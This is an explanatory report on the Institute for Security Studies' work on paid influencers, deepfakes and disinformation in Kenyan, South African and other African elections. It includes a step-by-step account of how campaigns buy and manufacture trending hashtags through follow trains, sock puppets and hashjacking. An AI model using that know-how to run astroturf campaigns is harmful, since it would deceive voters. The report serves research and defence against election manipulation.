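# The Institute for Security Studies on AI, deepfakes and disinformation in African elections

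## From Kenya's 2022 election to the warnings before South Africa's 2024 vote

The Institute for Security Studies (ISS) is an African research institute with its head office in Pretoria and regional offices in Addis Ababa, Dakar, Nairobi and Yaoundé. Jakkie Cilliers, a former lieutenant colonel in the South African army, founded it with PB Mertz in 1991. It is a non-profit trust, and the ISS's *How we work* lists the European Union, several European governments and the Open Society Foundations among its donors, which is relevant context for its writing on Russia. Its daily commentary series, ISS Today, has more than a million online readers a year, according to the ISS's *Media* page, and newspapers in South Africa and Nigeria republish the articles. Karen Allen and Jean le Roux produce most of the institute's work on elections and online manipulation. Allen is a former BBC foreign correspondent,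 according to DW's *AI-powered disinformation* (2025). Le Roux also works for the Digital Forensic Research Lab, a unit of the Atlantic Council in Washington that investigates disinformation.

Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread to deceive others, while misinformation is spread without that intent. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request, and its output is also called synthetic media. A deepfake is audio, video or an image, made or altered with AI, in which a person seems to say or do something they did not. Once voters know that deepfakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Influence for hire, which ISS calls "influence as a service", is the sale of online reach to political clients in the form of hashtags, posts, likes and ready-made audiences. ISS began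 its election work by examining influence for hire in a Kenyan campaign where AI played very little part.

### The Kenyan market

Kenya voted on 9 August 2022. William Ruto, the deputy president, beat Raila Odinga, whom the outgoing president Uhuru Kenyatta had backed, and the Supreme Court upheld the result on 5 September. Two days later, Allen published an early assessment of the campaign in the Institute for Security Studies' *Just who is stirring up disinformation in Africa?* (2022). Observers had been watching for foreign involvement, with some reason, since the British consultancy Cambridge Analytica had worked for Kenyatta in 2013 and 2017. Allen instead found a growing industry of Kenyans who sold their social media presence to candidates, sometimes to rivals at the same time. Odanga Madung, a data journalist and Mozilla Foundation researcher, told her that any disinformation campaigns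 appeared to be "100% homegrown". He and Brian Obilo had already counted at least 11 campaigns, with more than 23,000 tweets from 3,700 accounts, for the foundation's *Inside the shadowy world of disinformation for hire in Kenya*.

The full study, *A question of influence?* (Allen, le Roux and Beti, 2023), followed in July 2023 and covered the months before the vote, the vote itself and the aftermath. The team, which included the Kenya-based policy analyst Bonface Beti, examined more than eight million Facebook and Twitter documents and interviewed influencers and people who watch them, including the journalist John-Allan Namu of Africa Uncensored. Allen summarised the study a month after it was published in the Institute for Security Studies' *Africa, beware the dangers that digital influence poses for elections*.

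The interviewees described a tiered market. Someone influential could earn about US$1,000 to US$2,000 for a tweet, and similar sums for generating a hashtag. Allen later gave a top price of US$7,000 for a hashtag in the Institute for Security Studies' *Elections will reveal SA's exposure to digital influence as a service* (May 2024). These figures are high, and influencers have an interest in overstating their rates. Other reporters heard much lower figures. In the Borneo Bulletin's *Election influencers for hire*, an AFP story from 2022, a strategist managing 70 influencers charged at least 50,000 Kenyan shillings (US$430) a day for a trending hashtag. Three influencers from Ruto's side said in Global Voices' *How to use social media to win an election* (2023) that they made about 1,000 shillings (US$7) per campaign, up from 700 before the election season. These two accounts are fairly consistent,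 since 50,000 shillings split among 70 people is about 700 each, before the strategist takes his share. So US$7,000 was probably what a well-connected organiser could occasionally get, while most of the people posting earned a few dollars per campaign.

Many of those people were students. Influencers told ISS that they worked in groups and hired foot soldiers from universities to push a message at scale, and Global Voices puts the average age at 25. Some also used bots, which ISS's data team found on both the Ruto and the Odinga side. One of Ruto's influencers, still a full-time student, later took a salaried job at State House, where he posts about the president's projects. Platform bans do not seem to have deterred influencers. At the study's launch seminar, *Impact of digital influence on Africa's elections*, ISS reported that they boasted of being banned, in one case "at least six times".

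Some of this labour went into attacking institutions as well as praising candidates. Influencers who supported Ruto spread a "deep state" story, claiming that the government he had served in was corrupt and had captured the press, the police and the courts. The story distanced Ruto from his own record. A campaign under the name Hustler Nation Intelligence Bureau urged followers to name and shame supposed enemies of the state, which Allen likened to vigilantism. One prominent influencer picked public fights with news organisations to raise his engagement. His associates called this a "deliberate tactic", but denied that they wanted to undermine the media. They did have a grievance, as the Media Council of Kenya found that Odinga had 61.2 per cent of mainstream coverage of the two leading candidates and Ruto 38.2 per cent.

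The full study rightly softened "100% homegrown" to "largely homegrown". GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology, recounts that in February 2023 journalists exposed an Israeli firm known as Team Jorge for its involvement in the Kenyan elections. GNET also describes a barrage of deepfakes in 2021 that let Kenyan politicians disown genuine clips. That would be an early case of the liar's dividend, but nothing like this appears in the ISS articles or in Global Voices' account. The fakes they list are cruder: a 2013 speech by Barack Obama passed off as new, invented newspaper front pages, old crowd photographs and a bogus manifesto.

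Allen wrote in 2022 that early indications suggested social media had shaped the race. Her later articles give prices, tactics and volumes, which are evidence of a busy market for disinformation but only weak evidence that it persuaded voters.

### How a campaign buys an audience

Le Roux advised looking more at how messages spread online than at what people say. The steps below combine accounts from ISS and people in the trade. The example is an influencer who normally posts about trainers and mobile phones.

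1. She builds a following. Ordinary product posts bring in some of it. A follow train, a group of accounts that agree to follow one another, brings in more and makes her look more popular than she is.

2. An election approaches, and a political client pays her to create a hashtag, like a post or share something with a political message inside. The client is buying what Allen called a "prepackaged" audience, in the Institute for Security Studies' *Online influence and disinformation* of March 2024. The influencer need not care who wins. The message may be as blunt as a call to vote for someone, or it may tell people to stay at home.

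3. Organisers recruit a crowd, often through WhatsApp groups. One person may run ten accounts or more, many of them sock puppets, which are invented identities with somebody else behind them. Cheboi (2023), an investigator at the African data-journalism network Code for Africa, notes that operators use the same puppets for several clients, and that this makes the networks harder for AI tools to identify and track.

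4. The crowd posts the same hashtag in a short burst, so that the platform's software lists it as trending and shows it to strangers. Twenty accounts used to be enough. The Kenyan blogger Cyprian Nyakundi put the later requirement at more than 30 accounts and 1,600 posts over about two hours, with different wording, locations and internet addresses. That comes to some fifty posts per account, or one roughly every two minutes.

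5. Alternatively, the crowd takes over a hashtag that is already popular and pushes its own message to the people who follow it. This is hashjacking, and those followers often have no idea that it has happened.

The result is astroturfing, an organised campaign that passes for spontaneous opinion. Ordinary users who share the posts in good faith become part of the campaign, and journalists who report on the trend spread it further.

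It is unclear how well the disguise works. One aspiring influencer told the BBC in *Kenya election* that everyone on Twitter knows when a politician is paying for a hashtag. The operation also extended to Facebook and WhatsApp. Candidates bought whole Facebook groups so that members would see only praise, and groups on both platforms targeted particular ethnic communities in local languages that moderators and fact-checkers tended to miss.

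Producing many posts that do not look alike is the expensive part of creating a trend, and a generative AI chatbot does it for almost nothing. One influencer told ISS that tools such as ChatGPT would "greatly assist" his future campaigns.

### What ISS expected in South Africa

South Africa was due to vote in 2024, and the governing African National Congress (ANC) was at risk of losing its majority. In August 2023, Allen compared the country with Kenya in the Institute for Security Studies' *Risks of digital influence*. She expected South African influence merchants to copy Kenyan methods, and thought Kenyan ones might sell their services abroad. At least one influencer said he had worked on several African elections. She argued that South Africa was vulnerable because it had more than twice as many social media users as Kenya (over 25 million, against 11.8 million). This is a weak argument,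 because having more users doesn't make a population easier to deceive. Her other reasons were stronger: South Africa had divisions of race, class and gender that an influence campaign could exploit, and few public campaigns about the authenticity of content. She saw the country's strong and varied press as a counterweight to these risks.

By May 2024 ISS researchers were already seeing follow trains and hashjacking in South Africa. Allen also reported a finding by the Centre for Analytics and Behavioural Change and Murmur that anonymous accounts at the core of an ANC faction's online network had switched, apparently overnight, to uMkhonto weSizwe (the MK party), the new party of former president Jacob Zuma. She described this as something like consensual hashjacking, and said it was unclear whether the motive was political or commercial. Some of these tactics may not have been imported,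 because South Africa had its own tradition to draw on. The same faction had links to the "Gupta bots" of 2017, fake accounts that spread a racially divisive story about "white monopoly capital". The British public relations firm Bell Pottinger had promoted that story for the Gupta brothers, businessmen at the centre of a corruption scandal.

ISS's writers were less certain about Russia than their more quotable lines suggest. Le Roux said he did not want to make Russia "the bogeyman", but thought it had the technical skill and an interest in keeping the ANC in power. It had reportedly advised the ANC on discrediting the opposition in 2019. Allen told TechCentral, a South African technology news site, in November 2023 that she would hesitate to single Russia out, and she seemed more worried about racially divisive messaging "at scale", whoever was behind it. By March 2024 she was describing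 Russia as "accused number one". She cited the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, a US defence department institute, which had counted 23 disinformation campaigns aimed at Africa since 2014, 16 of them linked to Russia. That count makes Russian activity in Africa likely in general, but is weak evidence about any one election. The analyst Frans Cronje told TechCentral that Russia probably did less in South Africa than the European Union or China, judging by budgets and operations, and that trying to restrict foreign influence leads to censorship.

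The third warning came from Allen, who feared that deepfakes in audio, video and text would spread too fast and too widely for newsrooms and watchdogs to answer in time. She already had one example, a fake video in which Donald Trump endorsed the MK party. In *Disinformation, governance and the South African election*, a piece for ISS's African Futures blog, Phumzile Van Damme (2024) identified WhatsApp as the likely channel. South Africa had about 45 million internet users, she wrote, and 93 per cent of them relied on WhatsApp, where no moderator sees what people forward. This was her reply to people who thought generative AI a small threat in Africa because too few Africans were online. Paywalls made things worse, because readers who could not afford verified news passed on whatever was free. She expected South Africa's free press and independent courts to make it more resistant than many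 of its neighbours, and left open whether parties would use generative AI much.

### What ISS asked for

ISS's first proposal was early detection, in which fact-checkers such as Africa Check would form a coalition, find false claims near their source and expose them before they spread. As evidence, Allen cited Kenya, where she wrote that early detection had helped to limit attempts at voter suppression. In *How Kenya's election misinformation spreads faster than facts*, a gloomier assessment published in The Standard in 2026, a researcher who interviewed practitioners and analysed 150 fact-checks from the 2022 election describes a "timing trap". False claims spread faster than anyone can carefully check them, and in a polarised race people judge a correction by which side it helps. Kenya had this problem despite having plenty of fact-checkers. It most affects corrections made after a claim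 has spread, and some Kenyan groups had tried to avoid it by warning the public in advance about rumours they expected from earlier elections. Money was also a problem, and Allan Cheboi told the ISS seminar that more of it was available to influencers than to those working against them.

The second proposal was digital literacy. If unpaid users and reporters unknowingly supply much of a campaign's reach, teaching them to recognise a manufactured trend reduces that reach. Allen particularly wanted journalists to stop amplifying engineered hashtags. Agbele, in *Disinformation in Kenya's 2022 election*, also recommended public education, along with more research into what drives disinformation. Neither reports measured results from such a programme.

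Third, ISS wanted direct work with the platforms, because only they can quickly remove or label content. The electoral commission, the editors' forum and the watchdog Media Monitoring Africa had already called on the large companies to cooperate, and their plan included Real411, a public complaints service. Allen admitted it had been hard to get the companies to understand African conditions. She thought South Africa had a better chance than most because of its growing market and diplomatic weight.

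The most specific demand was for access to platform data. ISS was one of 11 South African research groups behind a statement, led by the think tank Research ICT Africa, that asked X, Facebook, TikTok and others to open their data to accredited African researchers. Researchers in the United States and the European Union had privileged access that African researchers lacked. Without a connection to a platform's application programming interface, which lets software collect posts in bulk, large-scale research is costly and limited. The signatories also wanted to check how well the companies dealt with harmful content, which outsiders cannot do if they see only what the companies choose to show. Some of the other proposals depend on this access, because nobody can detect a coordinated network early without seeing how its accounts behave together. In April 2025 the Institute for Security Studies'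 *AI and Africa's 'counterfeit' journalists* reported that Research ICT Africa was still asking for the data.

### The case against new laws

Legislation was deliberately left off the list. In March 2024, just after the European Union voted on its AI Act, Allen wrote that legal regulation was probably unsuitable in Africa. Allen argued that many states lacked the institutional strength to make such laws work, and that an overzealous government might use them against legitimate conversation, as had happened in Nigeria during #EndSARS. A partnership to promote digital literacy would probably be more practical.

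#EndSARS was a protest movement against an abusive police unit, which Nigerians organised on social media in October 2020. According to Freedom House, the government blocked websites connected with the protests and pressed others to remove content. Human Rights Watch's *Nigeria* reports that the central bank told private banks to freeze supporters' accounts, and that the broadcasting regulator fined three television stations for using social media footage it considered unverified. About a day after the fines, as ICIR's *CSOs kick as government again pushes for anti-social media law* recounts, the information minister cited the protests as grounds for a law on social media. In July 2024 the court of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, ruled that Nigeria had violated the freedoms of expression and assembly, a judgment that the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *ECOWAS Court Overlooked Nigeria's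 Due Diligence Obligations in #ENDSARS Decision* discusses.

*Bad Law* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2021) examined rules on "false information" in 11 African countries and compared them with 1,200 claims that fact-checkers had found false. *Punitive laws are failing to curb misinformation in Africa*, an article in The Conversation, summarises the results. Between 2016 and 2020 the number of such laws rose from 17 to 31. A third of them required no evidence of harm. Most of the people punished were opposition politicians or journalists, and none belonged to a government or ruling party. The 11 countries together took just 12 enforcement actions in three months, and a quarter of these had a legitimate aim.

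This is strong evidence against laws that fine or jail people for saying false things, but Allen's conclusion was broader. In 2020 Nigeria used its central bank and broadcasting regulator against protesters and did not need a new disinformation law, so holding back from legislation would not have protected them. After the government blocked Twitter the following year, the ECOWAS court's remedy was to order it to adopt a legal framework that respects human rights, as Media Defence's *Judgment* reports. *Bad Law* itself speaks well of a Malawian rule that requires broadcasters to air a reply when someone can show that a claim was false, and finds it plausible that enforcement in some Ugandan and South African cases reduced harm.

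The point about weak institutions also applies least to the country Allen was writing about, whose courts, press and electoral commission ISS counted among its strengths. The point is in tension with the demand for data, too. European researchers get part of their access through the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to provide it, while African researchers were asking platforms to share data voluntarily. Allen's argument is strong against laws that punish speakers, but much weaker against laws that make platforms or political parties disclose what they are doing.

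She repeated the view in April 2025, writing that an act like Europe's arguably should not be copied across Africa. By August 2026, ISS Today's coverage of the Act was somewhat more favourable. The institute's *Why the EU's new AI law matters for South African newsrooms* found "important lessons" in the Act's rules on labelling and accountability, a few weeks before South Africa's electoral commission gazetted its own binding code.

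## What was found in South Africa's 2024 election

South Africans voted on 29 May 2024. The ANC fell to 40 per cent, losing the majority it had held since 1994, and formed a government of national unity with its main rival, the Democratic Alliance (DA). The MK party, which had registered only the previous September, won 14.58 per cent. The Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), led by Julius Malema, won 9.58 per cent. Shortly before the vote, the Institute for Security Studies had said that researchers would watch for deepfakes and for techniques that trick platforms' algorithms into creating echo chambers. The researchers found a few deepfakes, most of them poor, and a lot of paid and coordinated posting.

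### The Trump and Biden fakes

On 9 March 2024 Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla, a daughter of Jacob Zuma and a leading figure in his party, shared a video on X in which Donald Trump appeared to urge all South Africans to vote for MK. She added several laughing emojis. The post drew more than 150,000 views, and X labelled it "manipulated media", according to *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024) by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab).

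The Indonesian fact-checking site TurnBackHoax, in *Salah video Trump promosikan sebuah partai di Afrika Selatan* (2024), traced the footage in the fake Trump endorsement to a 2017 NBC News interview in which Lester Holt asked him about firing the FBI director James Comey. In *Trump backs South Africa's uMkhonto weSizwe Party?*, a fact-check for Africa Check, Alexander (2024) noticed that Trump's lips did not match the words. A reverse image search on screenshots then led to the same interview, where his tie, flag pin and the angle of his face matched the clip. In the full 13 minutes Trump never mentions the party, which did not exist at the time. The likely tool was Parrot AI, a "celebrity voice generator" that lets a user pick a famous person and type a script. An earlier fake made from the same NBC footage, in which Trump scolded Nigerians for criticising their president, still carried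 the Parrot AI logo.

Africa Check published this on 11 April, a month after the post. The delay probably did little harm, because many X users had immediately called the video a fake. Two accounts replied with other fakes of Trump, in which he warned viewers about the first video and then endorsed a different party.

Van Damme thought the clip's pictures were shoddy but its voice was convincing, down to the way a foreigner would mispronounce African-language words. She saw some users who were unsure whether it was real, and suspected that people rejected it mainly because Trump was so unlikely to endorse a South African party. Africa Check was less impressed with this kind of video and described robotic speech and badly copied accents. If Van Damme is right, the episode is not very reassuring, because people would have had less reason to reject a fake voice with a believable message, such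 as a change of polling station.

*Disinformation and Electoral Integrity in South Africa's 2024 Polls* (2024), a brief from the African digital rights organisation CIPESA, describes a deepfake of Joe Biden that started on TikTok. It appeared on Facebook and X on 8 March, the day before Zuma-Sambudla's post. In it, Biden appeared to threaten immediate sanctions if the ANC won and to declare South Africa an enemy state. At least one person who shared it on X said it was a deepfake. A member of the public also sent a copy to Africa Check's WhatsApp tip line, so it was circulating in private chats too.

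Other fakes had the rapper Eminem backing the EFF and the South African singer Lira backing MK, which she publicly denied. One AI image showed a road full of potholes in front of Table Mountain. Its maker had labelled it as art, but somebody else then posted it as a picture of the other side of Cape Town.

### What ISS measured

The institute's main work on this election is a year-long study by Allen and le Roux. It launched the resulting paper, *Under the influence?*, in February 2025. The team collected about 1.2 million documents from X and more than 177,000 from Facebook, and interviewed some of the country's most prominent political influencers. They used software from Murmur Intelligence, a social media analysis firm whose director, Aldu Cornelissen, was on the team.

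The IEC, which runs the elections, was one of the main targets of disinformation. According to the Institute for Security Studies' launch notice, *How did online disinformation shape South Africa's May 2024 election?*, people began seeding false stories about electoral institutions and the voting process long before voting day. Other monitors recorded posts claiming that the pens at polling stations held evaporating ink, or that officials would hand out pencils and rub out the marks. The most persistent rumour was that if you stayed at home, your vote went to the ANC. DFRLab found versions of it going back to at least 2011. People on WhatsApp also impersonated the IEC's chairperson and chief executive and offered to influence the result.

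The MK party's own campaign was more serious. Van Damme, Findlay and Cornelissen (2024), in *Generative AI and its influence on South Africa's 2024 elections*, call it a "Big Lie" strategy. Three days before the vote, they write, party members stormed IEC storage sites and posted pictures of blank ballot boxes, implying that somebody was stealing votes. Researchers warned the public about the story while it was still spreading, which is the early detection that ISS had asked for. The party later pushed the story less, though it went on fighting the results in court. But it had also done unexpectedly well in the election, so it is hard to say how much the warning helped.

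The MK and EFF communities were the most vocal in the ISS sample. Greg Mills, a former director of South Africa's Brenthurst Foundation, quotes the full study as putting MK at almost 25 per cent of the sample and the EFF at 20 per cent, about 1.7 times MK's share of the vote and twice the EFF's. ISS's March 2025 summary, *Africa's democracies must guard against local online influencer networks*, attributes part of this to paid influencers, some of whom also believed in the party they were promoting. Cornelissen and his co-authors trace much of the paid industry to young EFF supporters who learned the work for the party and then sold their services to others. The researchers also saw big influencers promote one party and attack another, then do the reverse in a later campaign.

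The DA was the fourth-largest community, and it seems to have put more of its money into ordinary political advertising, where voters can see who is paying. CIPESA reports that parties spent 4.94 million rand on Google ads between January and late May, and that the DA and the smaller Freedom Front Plus accounted for almost 80 per cent of it.

In the most novel finding, one leading South African influencer told ISS that before the polls he had picked fights with Kenyans on X over the rivalry between the two countries. This tactic, known as rage bait, provokes angry replies that put his account in front of the repliers' own followers, giving him a bigger audience for later posts. He said he was starting to do the same in Botswana, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Allen had expected in 2023 that Kenyans would export their services to South Africa, but this influencer was a South African building his audience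 in Kenya.

### The campaign against the Democratic Alliance

ISS also identified a coordinated campaign against the DA, known as "Dumb Alliance" and run mostly through paid accounts. According to Mills, who openly sympathises with the DA, the network produced nearly 80,000 posts using 11 hashtags. He also reports that at least 375 accounts shared links to the website dumballiance.com, and that a core of about 25 accounts each promoted seven or more of the hashtags. The main themes were that the DA was a party for whites, that it was rigging the election and, after the vote, that it did not belong in the government.

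The figure of 80,000 may be too high for the campaign itself. Some of the hashtags, such as #dontstealourvotes and #boycottelections, do not mention the DA, and angry MK supporters could have used them against the IEC without being paid or asked to.

One influencer told ISS that Russian agents had given him ready-made material and paid him up to R50 (US$2.70) each time he liked a post. According to Mills, the client had approached the influencer by direct message on X, and the material attacked the DA. ISS could not verify the influencer's claim, but confirmed that he was a leading figure online and that his account was suspended in June 2024.

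A leak has since made his story more believable. *Maintaining friendly powers at all costs* (Layan and Peruchon, 2026), an investigation for the journalism consortium Forbidden Stories, draws on 76 internal documents from "The Company", a network run by Russia's foreign intelligence service. European security sources and specialist researchers have authenticated the leak. According to these documents, Russian operatives launched dumballiance.com, the site ISS had tracked, and paid nearly a dozen South African influencers an average of US$150 for each post against the DA. That is far more than R50, but it was for writing posts for a large following, not liking them. One of the influencers confirmed his rate but denied working for Russians. He thought they would have used a local middleman, and the documents list one. The ANC's secretary general, Fikile Mbalula, whom the documents describe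 as thanking the Russians for their help, says his party never asked for or received any. In June 2026 the DA asked the IEC to investigate (Creamer Media, *DA requests IEC investigation over ANC Russia disinformation network*, 2026).

It is now fairly likely that Russia paid for part of the campaign, but much less clear that the spending achieved much. The Company told its superiors that one operation, which blamed the DA for the country's power cuts, had reached 3.6 million people, but contractors have good reason to exaggerate their results. When Murmur Intelligence later searched for another operation, "DA Racists", it found 214 posts. If the 80,000 figure is even roughly right, most of the hostile traffic must have used other slogans. Some of it surely came from South Africans who had their own clients or their own reasons to dislike the DA.

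Later writers have also overstated what the ISS study found. Plaut (2026), in *Russia and South Africa's elections*, calls it a study for the BBC that found a multitude of Russian attempts to influence the vote. It was not for the BBC, and ISS says the research did not try to identify foreign campaigns. ISS judged that overt foreign influence appeared to have been limited.

### The limits of the sample

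The ISS data are good evidence that a market for influence existed, and of who used it and what they said, but they cannot be used to show that it changed any votes.

Part of the problem is that the sample relies heavily on X. By CIPESA's figures, X had about 4.1 million users in South Africa and Facebook about 26 million, yet the sample holds nearly seven times as many documents from X as from Facebook. X is a poor guide to what the average voter saw, though it is worth studying because the country's politicians and journalists argue there, and a story that starts there can reach everyone else through the news. The sample also leaves out TikTok, where both the Trump and the Biden fakes seem to have begun, and WhatsApp, which nearly everyone uses. In allAfrica's *Lies, Damned Lies and Dodgy Data*, a researcher named Timcke argues more broadly that most South African politics does not happen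 on platforms and that newspapers, television and radio still matter.

Post counts also reflect how active the posters are. According to the study, so much content from one community means either that its members are very keen or that the content was amplified inauthentically, and the totals alone cannot show which. Measuring an effect on votes would have required data on who saw the material and how they voted compared with similar people who had not seen it, which nobody collected. The results of the two parties with the most content in the sample do not suggest a simple relationship between volume and votes either. MK did surprisingly well, while the EFF, which accounted for a fifth of the sample, finished below 10 per cent. An X user mocked EFF leader Julius Malema with an AI image of him crying and holding a balloon marked "9%".

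### How much of it was AI

Fact-checkers and researchers found little AI-generated disinformation in South Africa's 2024 election. Africa Check's staff wrote in *Expectations versus reality* (2024) that they had been "ready to drown" in AI fakes of Ramaphosa and of ballot boxes, but they saw only a modest number of clumsy impersonations. People still viewed these hundreds of thousands of times, even though some showed the AI tool's watermark. Most of the false content Africa Check saw did not involve AI. It consisted of real pictures with false captions, forged memos and invented headlines, and in one case people passed off a May Day gathering in the Caribbean as an MK rally. DFRLab also found few AI fakes compared with older kinds of disinformation, and saw no evidence that they had affected the result. Van Damme and colleagues found few examples and no sign of a significant impact.

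These three assessments agree, but they are not independent. Van Damme and colleagues rely on Africa Check's conclusion, and DFRLab takes several of its cases from Africa Check's work. They also overlap with ISS, since le Roux works for DFRLab and Cornelissen worked on both the ISS study and the paper with Van Damme. That paper's publisher, Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, has given the DA in-kind support, according to Plaut. This is relevant to the paper's claim that the DA's online supporters have no known history of inauthentic tactics, though it gives the authors no obvious reason to play down AI. Most importantly, everyone looked mainly at material that was public or that somebody had reported.

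WhatsApp is the obvious gap in the evidence. *South Africa*, from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), notes that researchers have no way to study private messages there, though groups are a little easier to study. Gondwe (2025), in *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, examined 22,384 messages from 47 politically active groups and concluded that AI deepfakes, emotional manipulation and the groups' shared ideology helped false political stories spread. This is the best evidence against the view that AI hardly mattered. However, the groups were chosen because they were political, which is where one would expect such content, and the study relied on an AI tool to do the checking. It doesn't overturn the other studies, but it is a good reason to say that little was seen rather than that there was little.

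Van Damme and colleagues attribute the scarcity of deepfakes to public awareness and a free press. They cite an Ipsos survey in which 77 per cent of South Africans agreed that AI makes realistic fake news easier to produce, only three points above the worldwide figure of 74 per cent. The survey also found that 75 per cent of South Africans were confident they could spot fake news, but this measures confidence, not skill. The paper also uses trust in the news media as an indicator, but that trust fell from 61 per cent in 2022 to 57 per cent in 2024, and a national average could not register the effect of a handful of videos. Africa Check offers the simpler and more convincing explanation that the old methods were working well, so nobody needed new ones. If so, the lack of deepfakes in 2024 is little guide to what will happen once good ones are as easy to make as a false caption.

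On the public record, deepfakes did not overwhelm newsrooms in 2024 as Allen had feared, but her warnings about influence for hire were much more accurate. Daily Maverick (2025) found the same pattern a year after the vote, with sudden bursts of near-identical posts from users who advertise that they will promote anything for a price.

### The lessons ISS drew

In March 2025 the Institute for Security Studies (ISS) repeated its call for digital literacy training, this time particularly for civil servants, journalists and non-governmental organisations. This is better targeted than general public education, because their reposts spread stories from X to the wider public. ISS offered as a model the campaigns that banks and other firms run against cybercrime, though it admitted that the solution wasn't perfect. It does not discuss the difference in incentives. Banks pay for these campaigns because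 fraud costs them money, but companies don't lose money when voters believe false claims, such as that the IEC's pens contain vanishing ink.

ISS also wanted African leaders and their European allies to jointly lobby technology companies to respond to local conditions. It was not optimistic about regulation. Trump, back in office, had just signed an order to stop what he called government censorship on social media, and American platforms had less reason than before to fear other countries' rules. At a conference on the study, officials from the IEC and the government's communication service conceded that false content had flourished despite their efforts. The IEC had partnered with Google, Meta and TikTok, and complaints to Real411 rose about six-fold during the election period, as Harrisberg (2024) reported for the news site Context. Conference participants expected AI to make campaigns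 harder to track and more campaigns to move into small local networks on WhatsApp, where the partnership with Google would be of little help.

ISS's most concrete worry was Meta's plan to stop using outside fact-checkers. The study had found that fact-checkers and the traditional media played a major part in debunking false stories, and Africa Check did some of that work as a paid partner of Meta. When it rated the Eminem clip as fake, for example, Instagram put a "False information" warning on a copy and linked to the article. ISS feared that such warnings could disappear. Meta had announced the change in January 2025 for the United States first, and had not yet decided to extend it to Africa. The replacement is a system of notes that users write, like the one on X. DFRLab had watched X's version during the South African campaign and found that notes were sometimes misleading, or appeared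 only after a claim had spread. Africa Check was not quick with the Trump video either, but its verdicts came from someone who had traced the footage.

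## AI disinformation across the continent, 2025 to 2026

Allen did her broadest work on AI and elections for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, rather than for the ISS. *AI-Generated Disinformation in Europe and Africa* (Allen and Nehring, 2025) reviewed more than 100 known cases from the two continents. Allen covered Africa, and Christopher Nehring of the Cyberintelligence Institute in Frankfurt covered Europe. They worked from press reports, fact-checks, earlier studies and interviews, and collected no new social media data. Many of their South African examples came from the ISS research, so the study is not an independent check on that research.

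A collection like this shows what people have done with AI, but not how often. The paper explains that neither people nor software can reliably recognise AI content, that researchers tend to notice a fake only once it is popular, and that researchers in Africa have little access to platform data. The collection probably omits fakes that never left a WhatsApp group.

Allen and Nehring sort what they found into six forms:

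- News websites whose articles and pictures come entirely from AI tools.
- AI images of events that never happened, or of real people in invented situations. Ordinary users make and share most of these.
- Deepfake video and audio.
- Short posts and comments that somebody generates in bulk and publishes through fake profiles.
- Fake profiles that software runs by itself, including the replies, likes and shares.
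- The liar's dividend, which does not require any use of AI.

### Nigeria, Mauritius and Sudan

Nigeria's 2023 election, which had no incumbent and three strong contenders, produced a lot of AI content. Fake videos showed Nollywood actors, Elon Musk and Donald Trump endorsing Peter Obi, the Labour Party candidate, and an AI image put him on the cover of *Time*. Another fake portrayed his rival Atiku Abubakar as planning to rig the vote. Hannah Ajakaiye, who investigated the material for the Institute for Security and Technology, thought its quality suggested that Obi's devoted followers had made some of the videos without being asked. If she is right, AI tools let unpaid supporters make videos that a campaign would once have had to commission.

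However, the Nigerian example that the study examines most closely is a video that Allen and Nehring call a cheapfake rather than a deepfake, meaning a clip that somebody has crudely edited or taken out of context. The TikTok video supposedly showed the governor of Borno State buying voter cards from displaced people. A celebrity shared it and demanded that the electoral commission act. The cards were actually aid vouchers, and the video had apparently already been used in a campaign in July 2022. Allen and Nehring also repeat a fact-checker's figures of 300,000 reactions and 60,000 views, at least one of which is almost certainly wrong.

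In Mauritius, the liar's dividend was at the centre of the November 2024 election. Leaked phone calls involving senior politicians, police officers, journalists and diplomats appeared online. In one, a senior police officer allegedly asked a doctor to alter a report on a death in custody. The prime minister said that AI had generated the recordings, and the authorities shut down social media but lifted the ban before the vote. He then lost an election he had been expected to win. According to Allen and Nehring, this was apparently the only African election in which AI disinformation made a decisive difference. That seems too strong, because the recordings were damaging for what was on them, and voters could also have been angry about the ban. The case is better evidence that a politician can fail to discredit recordings by calling them deepfakes.

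Dismissing genuine recordings as fake may work better where fakes are common. In Sudan's civil war, an anonymous TikTok account posted what seems to have been a cloned voice of the former president Omar al-Bashir. A fake recording of the army's chief ordering the killing of civilians reached 230,000 accounts, and some politicians shared it. Supporters of the army then claimed that recordings of the rival paramilitary leader, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, were AI-generated and that he was dead. A forensic investigation found the recordings to be authentic, but such investigations take time, and anyone can immediately call a recording fake and leave whoever has it to prove that it is genuine.

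### Is it an AI problem?

Allen and Nehring cite a serious objection to the focus on AI. In December 2024, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem, and that technology neither causes nor cures it. If a false caption works as well as a deepfake, removing AI would leave about as much disinformation as before. The Borno video fits this view well.

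According to the study, AI's effect on the 2024 elections was not what people had expected, but observers underestimated it in some regions, including India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Argentina and "many African countries".

The Institute for Security Studies paper concludes that AI disinformation remained limited in quantity, quality and impact during 2023 and 2024, that cheapfakes were still the main form of visual disinformation in Africa, and that the continent seemed to have less election disinformation than other regions. South Africa's Real411 service registered seven pieces of AI content among some 250 complaints, or about 3 per cent. A different measure from the 2024 European Parliament elections was also small, with AI content featuring in 4 to 5 per cent of the disinformation that fact-checkers examined.

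No one measured how the Nigerian fakes affected votes either. Nehring and a colleague had devised a rough test of the effect of last-minute deepfakes, which compares the final polls before the fake with the official result. The study does not make this comparison for Nigeria. A safer conclusion would have been that the effect of AI in many African countries is unknown.

The study's best evidence against Kapoor and Narayanan's argument comes from Rwanda, and it involves text, so a count of deepfakes would miss it. Researchers at Clemson University found a coordinated network on X that used ChatGPT to write large numbers of posts favourable to President Paul Kagame's government. They identified the use of ChatGPT because some accounts had accidentally published the instructions given to it. The posts were no more deceptive than a paid influencer's, but the chatbot made it possible to produce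 many more of them, in several languages and with enough variation to help them get past moderators. In Kenya in 2022, organisers had needed many people to do this.

### How Africa differs, and what the study recommends

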